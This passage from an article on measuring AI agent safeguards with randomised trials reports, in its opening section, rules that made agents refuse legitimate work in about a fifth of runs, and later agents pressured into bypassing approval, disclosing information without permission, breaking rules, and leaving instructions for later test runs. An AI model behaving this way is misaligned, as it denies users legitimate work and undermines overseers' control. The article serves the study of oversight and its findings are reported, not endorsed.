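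The overall success rate rose clearly, and the fall in completed work was not statistically significant. However, the rules caused needless refusals in about a fifth of the runs, a drawback that could be missed without counting these refusals separately.

Three reviewers also judged how the rules had affected each of the 300 runs that used them. They found a safety gain in 129 runs and an adverse effect in 32, and could attribute no effect to the rules in the other 139. In 29 of the 129 runs with a safety gain, the agent also failed to complete legitimate work, so the rules did some harm in 61 runs. Subtracting the 32 adverse effects from the 129 gains would give a net gain of 97 and hide most of that harm. Because an abandoned task and a deleted file are also not equally serious, an operator needs both counts to decide whether the gains justify the harm.

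These judgements are less certain than the rates in the table. Nobody can observe how a particular run would have gone without the rules, and some of the apparent gains would have come from ordinary variation between runs. Abnormal runs fell by 127, from 207 to 80, which roughly agrees with the judgements. But the reviewers could tell which runs had the rules, because the rules appeared in the traces. The three reviewers agreed closely, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.81, but a shared expectation could still have influenced them.

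The balance would also be different in ordinary work, where most tasks contain no trap. If one task in a hundred had a trap, the rules would prevent about 0.4 abnormal runs per hundred tasks. If they also made the agent abandon legitimate work in 1% of the tasks without a trap, the abandoned tasks would outnumber the prevented failures by more than two to one. The experiment cannot show whether this would happen, because every task in it had a trap. A test set for a safeguard should therefore include plenty of ordinary tasks.

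### What copies leave out

A copy of the system has no real users, so a replay reuses the replies that users gave to what the agent wrote the first time. If a safeguard makes the agent ask a different question, the recorded reply no longer fits. Odmark and colleagues replaced the person who approves risky actions with a program with a set delay and refusal rate. This is a good way to test whether an agent tries something else after a refusal, but it cannot show whether a tired employee would approve everything.

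Copies also tend to have short histories. Dai and Wang started every run in a fresh container so that nothing carried over, which makes the comparison cleaner but excludes effects that build up. An agent might respond to repeated blocks by saving a note on how to avoid them, and the note would matter only in later tasks. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* cites a benchmark, ChainSWE, in which the success rate per bug was 58.9% when the repository was reset to a correct state and 36.5% when the agent inherited the repository as earlier work had left it. An operator can copy several months of memory into a replay, but has to run the copies for weeks to see what the safeguard adds to that memory.

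Testing a safeguard on an isolated copy of the system does not show how outside agents and services would respond to the safeguard. The copy must not send real emails or place real orders, so the evaluator has to replace those agents and services with recordings or simulations. Suppose a safeguard stops a purchasing agent from accepting a price that has changed since the order. In live use, the supplier's agent might repeat the offer, split the order into smaller ones or contact an employee directly. A recording contains only what the supplier's agent did when the purchase went through, and a simulated supplier will do only what its designer thought of. To observe real suppliers and users and still have a comparison group, the evaluator needs several live instances, some with the safeguard and some without.

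## Randomised comparisons across live systems

Live instances differ in workload, users and chance events, so the evaluator should assign the safeguard to them at random. Across many instances, random assignment balances these differences between the two groups, including ones nobody has thought of. A model update or a busy month then affects both groups alike. The evaluator can randomise by agent, time period, single decision or whole instance, and a poor choice of unit can give a wrong answer however much data there is.

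### Why the instance is often the right unit

Suppose the software team gives its check on out-of-date writes to six of its twelve agents, chosen at random, and compares them with the other six. The agents share files. A checked agent no longer overwrites other agents' work, so it hands cleaner files to the unchecked agents, and they fail less often too. The failure rates per task might look like this:

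| Agents with the check | Checked agents | Unchecked agents | Whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Half | 2.0% | 2.5% | 2.25% |
| All | 1.5% | – | 1.5% |

The team would see a difference of 0.5 percentage points between its two groups, although giving the check to every agent would lower the failure rate by 1.5 points. The comparison can also exaggerate the check's benefit. If checked agents keep retrying their rejected writes, files change more often, and unchecked agents may work from outdated copies more often. If checked agents then failed 2% of the time and unchecked agents 4%, the check would seem to halve failures, even though the system as a whole failed as often as before.

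Vaccine researchers have the same problem, because vaccinated people also protect those around them. *Causal Estimands for Analyses of Averted and Avertible Outcomes* restates the definitions that Hudgens and Halloran published in 2008 for such cases. For the half-checked system in the table, they give:

- Direct effect: checked agents compared with unchecked agents in the same system, 2.0 − 2.5 = −0.5 points.
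- Spillover (or indirect) effect: unchecked agents in this system compared with agents in a system without the check, 2.5 − 3.0 = −0.5 points.
- Total effect: checked agents in this system compared with agents in a system without the check, 2.0 − 3.0 = −1.0 points, which is the sum of the direct and spillover effects.
- Overall effect: all agents in this system compared with all agents in a system without the check, 2.25 − 3.0 = −0.75 points.

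To decide whether every agent should have the check, the team needs a different figure, the 1.5-point difference between a system in which all agents have it and one in which none do. *Journey to the Centre of Cluster* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls this the global average treatment effect. *Causal Effects with Unobserved Unit Types in Interacting Human–AI Systems* (Overman, Shirani and Bayati, 2026) calls a similar quantity the total treatment effect, but averages it only over the people on a platform where people and AI agents interact. Because the names vary, a study should state which two situations it compares and whose outcomes it counts.

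An effect can spread between agents through messages even when they share no files. In *Workerville*, Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) gave worker agents the same 210 tasks under 16 combinations of user pressure, messages from other agents and stored memories. In the harmful conditions, for example, other agents praised shortcuts and encouraged the worker to bypass approval. Harmful influences raised the rates of unsafe behaviour by 21 to 48 percentage points, depending on the behaviour, and the rates rose in all six models tested. A safeguard that changes what one agent writes to the others could therefore change their behaviour too.

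To measure spillover separately, an evaluator can randomise twice, first setting the share of each instance's agents that will have the check, such as none or half, and then selecting which agents have it. *Maternal and child health intervention to promote behaviour change* reports a trial of this kind in Honduras, in which researchers assigned villages to different doses of a programme and then chose households within them. Untreated households in treated villages provided the evidence on spillover. The analysis assumes partial interference, meaning that households can influence each other within a village but not between villages.

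If the team needs only the comparison between all and none, it can skip the second step and assign whole instances, as the community trials in *Designs for Vaccine Studies* assign whole communities. The measured effect then includes any effects that agents in the same instance have on each other.

### Keeping the instances separate

Assigning whole instances works only if they do not affect each other. They should not share files, memory or messages, and the evaluator should look for less obvious links, such as a common account with an outside service, a shared usage limit or one employee who approves actions for all of them. *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* (Casheekar and Tangirala, 2026) cites a case from the UK AI Security Institute in which an agent left instructions and files behind, and agents in later test runs found and used them.

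Casheekar and Tangirala also tested how one run can affect another through a shared service when the runs otherwise start afresh. In each pair of runs, the first requested a change that the service applied immediately or up to a quarter of a second later. The first run altered the second run's score in all 150 pairs with a delay and in none of the 50 without one. It altered the score in none of 200 pairs when each run had its own storage area, and in none of 200 when the evaluators waited for the change to finish, restored the service and checked it before starting the second run. The delays were deliberate, so these counts do not measure how common the problem is, but they do show that resetting the task files is not enough to prevent it.

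If a link between two instances remains, Casheekar and Tangirala recommend either modelling it or counting the connected instances as one unit. The second option leaves fewer units but avoids overstating how much independent evidence the trial has.

A large organisation may have hundreds of agents in one connected network. Users of online platforms are connected in a similar way, and Chen and colleagues describe the usual way to randomise them, which is to divide the network into clusters of closely linked users and assign each whole cluster to one condition. This works best for users whose contacts all belong to one cluster, because those contacts are all in the same condition. In one Facebook network, only 8% of users were in that position. If a user is connected to c clusters and each gets the new feature with probability p, the chance that all of them get it is pᶜ. For an agent that reviews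 work from ten clusters, that chance is 1 in 1,024 when p is one half.

Relying on the well-separated users can also mislead. On a platform with about a billion users, Chen and colleagues found that these users differed from the rest in how much they used the service. In an agent network, agents linked to many clusters would often be coordinators and reviewers, so a trial that left them out would miss many failures between agents.

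### Instances side by side

In the simplest trial, several instances run at the same time, some with the safeguard and some without. The evaluator starts them all with the same files, memory and model version, randomly chooses which ones get the safeguard, and searches for failures equally hard in both groups. New tasks should also be assigned to instances at random, because employees who could choose might take their riskiest work to an instance that has the safeguard. Staff can unintentionally make the comparison less clear if the safeguard reveals a problem and they repair it in every instance, because the instances without the safeguard then benefit too.

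In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran a comparison with this structure in a simulated town where agents could talk, trade, vote and commit crimes. They ran five copies of the town, each with ten agents and the same rules, roles and starting resources. Four copies each used a different model, and the fifth mixed all four. Agents died if they ran out of energy or if the others voted to remove them.

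| World | Agents alive after 15 days |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 |
| Mixed | 3 of 10 |

The study's fifty agents provide only one observation per model, because agents in the same world depended on each other for resources and votes, and one bad decision early on could have doomed all ten. With one Claude world and one Grok world, chance alone would put the Claude world ahead half the time, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/2. Counting agents instead would make the evidence look much stronger. Ten of the twenty agents in these two worlds survived, all of them in the Claude world. If the agents had been independent and equally likely to survive, chance would produce that split once in 184,756 times.

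Akkil and colleagues ran each configuration several times and saw the same general pattern each time, but they report figures from only one representative run per configuration and make no statistical or causal claims. With three runs of each of two models, the smallest possible one-sided p-value from a permutation test would have been 1/20, because there are 20 ways to divide six runs into two groups of three.

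Pairing similar instances and randomising within each pair makes the groups more alike, but it also leaves fewer possible assignments. Three pairs allow only eight, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/8. An evaluator needs at least five pairs to get a p-value below 1/20.

Results from the mixed world suggest that assigning models to agents within a single world would have given different results. Grok agents broke explicit rules in 4.6% of their actions in their own world but in 0.4% in the mixed one. Claude agents broke none in their own world but did so in 0.04% of their actions in the mixed one. The size of these differences is uncertain because each figure comes from one run, the Grok world lost all its agents within four days, and two of the three Gemini agents committed 216 of the 237 violations in the mixed world.

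### Introducing the safeguard in random order

An operator who intends to give every instance the safeguard can still draw lots for the order. In a stepped-wedge trial, all instances start without it, and at each step chance decides which ones get it next. With four instances and five periods, the schedule might be:

| Instance | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
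| C | without | with | with | with | with |
| A | without | without | with | with | with |
| D | without | without | without | with | with |
| B | without | without | without | without | with |

In period 3, the evaluator can compare C and A, which have the safeguard, with D and B, which are still waiting. A model update in that period would affect all four. The usual analysis describes each failure rate as

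rate = level of the instance + level of the period + effect of the safeguard + noise,

where the effect counts only in periods with the safeguard. The first term allows for lasting differences between instances and the second for changes that affect every instance at once.

The order in which instances receive the change has to be random. If the operator starts with the instance that had the worst month, that instance will probably have fewer failures afterwards anyway. The instances still waiting also have to stay separate from those that already have the change. If staff apply what they learn from the early instances to the others, the comparison will understate the effect.

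The analysis may underestimate a safeguard's long-run benefit if that benefit grows over time. Once C and A have the safeguard, the analysis also uses them to estimate how failure rates change from one period to the next. If their rates keep falling because agents are still adapting to the safeguard, the analysis may count part of that fall as a general improvement. The evaluator can avoid this by estimating a separate effect for each period since the safeguard's introduction, but this takes more data. Four instances can receive the safeguard in 24 orders, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/24. Several groups of instances would be much better.

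### Switching one system on and off at random

An operator with a single instance can run a switchback trial, randomly choosing whether the safeguard is on or off in each period, such as a day. Overman and colleagues list this design among the methods for populations whose connections are unknown. It does not require a map of the connections because the whole system is in the same condition at any one time.

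Each period has to be isolated from the next. Suppose the failure rate is 3% after a long time without the check and 1.5% after a long time with it, but 30% of the effect depends on whether the check was running the previous day, through the files and notes left from that day. If the operator alternates, every day with the check follows a day without it, and the failure rate averages 1.95% with the check and 2.55% without it, a difference of only 0.6 percentage points. If the operator tosses a coin each morning, the difference is 1.05 points. Restricting the coin-toss comparison to days that follow a day in the same condition gives the full 1.5 points but uses only half of the data.

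Leaving a gap after each switch has a similar purpose. The operator can keep each condition for three days and discard the first day's data, which is a third of the total. This works if the effects of the previous condition fade within a day, but notes in the agents' memory may last much longer. The operator could keep a separate version of the memory for each condition and load the right one at every switch, although the agents' files and outside contacts would still be affected by both conditions.

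It is usually best to count tasks that are still running when the condition switches under the condition in which they began. Leaving them out would remove more tasks from whichever condition makes tasks take longer. The evaluator also has to wait for their final results. When Casheekar and Tangirala scored each run as soon as its agent stopped, they recorded 150 delayed changes as failures, although all of them went through shortly afterwards.

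Each period counts as one observation, however many tasks it contains. There are 252 ways to assign the safeguard to five of ten periods. The result applies directly only to this instance.

### Randomising decisions within a run

Some safeguards act at particular moments, such as a review of each action before an agent takes it. In *Knowing When to Intervene*, Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) randomise whether the review happens at each of those moments. Each time an agent proposes a tool call, the harness records everything that has happened so far, then with equal probability either sends the call to a reviewer or lets it go ahead directly. It randomises again at the next call.

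Deng could have tested Governor the same way. If the software had shown the warning in only a random half of the cases where a rule fired, every task in both groups would have lasted long enough for the rule to fire.

The effect of a review depends on which reviews follow it. Let h be the recorded history at decision t, and let π be the policy that decides about later reviews. Y(1; π) is the final outcome with a review now, and Y(0; π) is the outcome without one. Sawarni and colleagues define the "blip" effect as

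b(h; π) = E[Y(1; π) − Y(0; π) | history h],

the average difference that a review at this point makes to the final outcome. They estimate three quantities. To see how these differ, suppose a run has two tool calls and one mistake, which a review of either call would catch. The task succeeds 70% of the time without any review and 90% of the time with at least one.

| Quantity | What it compares | In the example |
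|---|---|---|
| Blip with randomised continuation | Reviewing the first call or not, with a coin toss for the second | 90 − 80 = 10 points |
| Blip with no-treatment continuation | Reviewing the first call or not, with no review of the second | 90 − 70 = 20 points |
| Policy gain | Following a policy, here "review every call", or never reviewing | 90 − 70 = 20 points |

Reviewing both calls gains 20 points, not 40, because no errors remain for the second review to catch. An operator therefore cannot estimate the effect of regular review by adding up the effects of single reviews.

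The blip with randomised continuation can be estimated directly from the experiment, because the later reviews were assigned at random. Sawarni and colleagues combine the known probabilities with predictions of the outcome, and their estimate stays unbiased even if the predictions are poor. The other two quantities are harder to estimate because few runs happen to follow the policy in question. If ten more calls follow, for example, only one run in 1,024 will have no further review. Sawarni and colleagues therefore use a statistical model of how the effect depends on the history, and their confidence intervals are reliable only if the model is right.

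The researchers checked this approach in a simulated online shop, where agents handled customers' requests. They used one set of 2,280 randomised runs to estimate the gain from each of nine policies, such as reviewing every call that looks up an order. They then tried each policy directly in 456 new runs. Both methods gave positive estimates for all nine policies, and the direct estimate fell within the model's interval for eight of them. The direct tests took 4,104 runs in total, and a tenth policy would have needed another 456.

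The same data can show where a review is most useful. On simulated phone tasks, reviewing calls related to time and calculations raised the score by 1.8 points (interval −0.2 to 3.8). Within that group, reviewing calls that construct a timestamp raised it by 6.9 points (1.2 to 12.6). But Sawarni and colleagues looked at 49 groups of calls and did not adjust the intervals for multiple comparisons. If reviews had no effect, two or three of the 49 intervals would be expected to exclude zero by chance. They recommend confirming such findings in a separate trial with the comparison specified in advance.

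These experiments used single agents, fairly small models and simulated users. In a multi-agent system, a run would have to include every agent that works on the task, and the evaluator should treat the whole run as the independent unit, as Sawarni and colleagues do. They also assume that runs do not affect each other. In a benchmark, the evaluator can ensure this by starting every run afresh, but in a live system, an agent might save a lesson from a review that another agent could then retrieve in a run without reviews.

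If people do the reviewing, the runs are also connected because reviewers divide their attention among them. A reviewer who sees half of all calls may look at each one more carefully than one who sees them all, so a trial that reviews half could overstate the benefit of reviewing everything. The method is also unsuitable for safeguards that are present throughout a run, such as a written rule in the prompt, because they aren't applied at a single moment.

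### Choosing what to compare

A trial of a safeguard needs one group, or arm, that uses the same system without the safeguard. Researchers can add further arms to study other questions. Zhu (2026), in *Fluid Structure, Rigid Record*, proposes a list of arms for testing an "agent organisation", in which agents receive temporary permissions for each task and separate groups of agents do the work, review it and supervise it. Zhu has built a prototype and tried it on small samples but has not compared the arms.

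| Arm | What comparing it with the full system would show |
|---|---|
| One strong agent | Whether using several agents is worthwhile at all |
| Agents with roles written in their prompts, which hand over work in conversation | Whether enforced permissions and written records achieve more than instructions |
| A fixed workflow | Whether adapting the team to each task helps |
| A recent competing system | Whether the design improves on what already exists |
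| The full system with one component removed | Whether that component contributes anything |

Operators can easily forget to include a single agent in the comparison. Suppose a safeguard lowers the failure rate of a twelve-agent system from 3% to 1.5%, but one strong agent doing the same work fails 1% of the time. The safeguard works, but the operator would still be better off using the single agent.

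Zhu also wants the arms to have the same models and computing budget. If having a second agent review every action makes the system use 50% more tokens, some of any improvement may come from the extra computation. The arm without the review should therefore be allowed to use as many tokens, for instance on a second attempt. In Sawarni and colleagues' experiments, GPT-6 Luna reviewed the work of GPT-5 nano and Claude Haiku 5.5. To judge whether such reviews are worth their cost, an operator would also want an arm in which GPT-6 Luna does the work itself.

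Removing one component at a time can fail to show the value of components that back each other up. Suppose the write check and a reviewer catch the same collisions. Removing either one leaves the failure rate at 1.5%, so both look useless, but removing both raises it to 3%. The trial therefore needs an arm without either. Luo and colleagues found that harmful influences also interact. Agents disclosed information without permission in 16.5% of cases with no harmful influence, 60.1% with two and 50.3% with three. Testing each influence separately would not have predicted this pattern.

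### How many instances a trial needs

Suppose the operator wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 3% to 1.5%, at the usual 5% level. If all tasks were independent, the number needed in each arm would be

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²
= 7.84 × (0.0291 + 0.0148) / 0.015² ≈ 1,530 tasks.

Tasks in the same instance share files, memory and users, so their outcomes tend to be alike. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how much. It is 0 if two tasks from the same instance are no more alike than tasks from different ones, and 1 if all tasks in an instance succeed or fail together. With m tasks per instance, the required number of tasks grows by a factor known as the design effect:

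1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With 100 tasks per instance and a ρ of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95. The trial then needs about 9,100 tasks in each arm, or 91 instances with the safeguard and 91 without it.

More tasks per instance help only up to a point. However long each instance runs, the number of instances per arm cannot fall below n × ρ, or about 76 in this example. The table gives the number of instances per arm for other values:

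| Intraclass correlation | 10 tasks each | 100 tasks each | 1,000 tasks each | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 222 | 91 | 78 | 76 |
| 0.01 | 167 | 30 | 17 | 15 |
| 0.001 | 154 | 17 | 3 | 2 |

The smallest numbers in the table are too optimistic, because the formula becomes unreliable with only a few instances. The table still shows that the numbers depend strongly on ρ, so an operator should estimate it from past records. When the average failure rate is 3%, a ρ of 0.05 means the instances' underlying rates have a standard deviation of about 3.8 percentage points. Most instances would then hardly ever fail and a few would fail very often. A ρ of 0.01 corresponds to 1.7 points and a ρ of 0.001 to half a point. Instances that start as identical copies and receive tasks at random may have similar failure rates at first, then diverge as their memories fill up.

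Measuring each instance's failure rate before the trial can reduce the number of instances needed. If these rates have a correlation of 0.7 with the rates during the trial, adjusting for them cuts the number by about half, from 91 to 46 per arm. Stepped-wedge and switchback trials gain precision in a similar way, since they compare each instance partly with itself.

The team could also reduce the sample it needs by measuring a more frequent outcome, such as all conflicting edits instead of only damaged files. Detecting a fall from 30% to 15% takes only about 118 independent tasks per arm, or seven instances with the same design effect. The team would first need evidence that preventing conflicting edits also prevents the damage.

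Each extra arm requires more instances. Zhu's list has five main arms and six versions with one component removed, which would need 1,001 instances at 91 per arm. Most operators should settle for two or three arms.

### Cost, ethics and rules for stopping

Computing may be the smaller part of the cost. Two arms of 91 instances with 100 tasks each make 18,200 tasks. At 12 cents per run, as in Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's replays, these would cost about $2,200, although longer tasks could easily cost a hundred times as much. It is usually harder to find 182 separate instances with real work to do, keep them apart for weeks and pay people to examine the failures.

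A live trial also leaves some people without a safeguard that may protect them. *Framing Helper Therapy to Support User Engagement*, which describes a randomised comparison within a public text-messaging service for mental health, gives two conditions for doing this fairly. These are equipoise, or genuine uncertainty about which version is better, and a fair distribution of the possible benefits. The service met the second condition by giving all users the same opportunities to take part.

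A filter that reliably stops leaks of private records would not meet the first condition, but the operator could still compare two versions of it. A stepped-wedge trial is also acceptable if the operator cannot install the filter everywhere at once, because some instances would have to wait anyway. If a check has real drawbacks, such as blocking a lot of legitimate work, there is often enough doubt to justify a comparison.

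Before the trial starts, the operator should decide what results would end it early. Someone who tests the results five times during a trial, at the 5% level each time, has about a 14% chance of finding a difference when there is none. Testing at the 1.6% level each time keeps that chance at 5%. Stopping for harm can require less evidence than stopping for success. For example, a single leak of private data could pause the trial, while a claim of benefit would have to wait for a planned analysis. Ideally, the person who applies these rules did not build the safeguard. Trials that stop early because of a striking result also tend to overestimate the effect, since they are more likely to stop when chance has inflated the result.

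Before the first assignment, the evaluator should publish a dated plan covering the unit, the arms, the main outcome, the number of instances, the analysis and how unfinished tasks will be handled. A trial of agents also needs a rule for changes by the model provider. For example, all instances could switch to a new model on the same day, with results reported separately for each model.

Without such a plan, choices made during analysis can influence the result. For the phone tasks, Sawarni and colleagues chose the structure of their statistical model after looking at diagnostics from the data, and they state that their intervals do not account for this choice. Zhu has published five predictions ahead of any trial, but they are too vague for a trial to clearly refute. One is that temporary permissions will reduce risk "without an unacceptable rate of legitimate denial", but Zhu does not define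 what rate would be unacceptable.

### Operators with only one system

Many operators don't have even six instances, let alone 182, so they cannot run a trial of parallel instances. They may still be able to randomise something. A switchback trial needs only one instance, and randomising reviews within runs produces many assignments in a few days. An operator that already introduces safeguards in stages across several departments can draw lots for the order with almost no extra work. Companies that host agent systems for many customers are much better placed to run parallel trials, because each customer's system may be a separate instance.

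Organisations can also pool their results. *Methods for Assessing Spillover in Network-Based Studies of HIV/AIDS Prevention* notes that trials that randomise both groups and the people within them may need several study sites to have enough separate groups. Suppose twelve organisations each run a small switchback trial of the same check, and each gets the same results as the software team did earlier: nine failures in 600 tasks without the check and three in 300 with it. The team's 95% interval for the rate ratio ran from 0.18 to 2.5. If failures are independent, pooling the twelve trials narrows the interval to between 0.46 and 0.97.

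Real results would vary more between organisations, so the combined interval should be wider. Pooling also requires the organisations to use the same version of the safeguard, define failures in the same way and look for them equally hard. They should commit to sharing their results before they see them. Otherwise, those with disappointing results may keep them private, which would make the pooled estimate too favourable. Combining twelve simple before-and-after comparisons would not be a substitute. If all twelve organisations had added the check after a bad week, the pooled estimate would be precise but biased.

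Pooling does not provide enough tasks to study very rare failures. A trial would need about 4.7 million independent tasks in each arm to detect that a safeguard halves a failure rate of one in 100,000 tasks. For these failures, injecting the fault into isolated copies is more practical, even though the copies lack real users.
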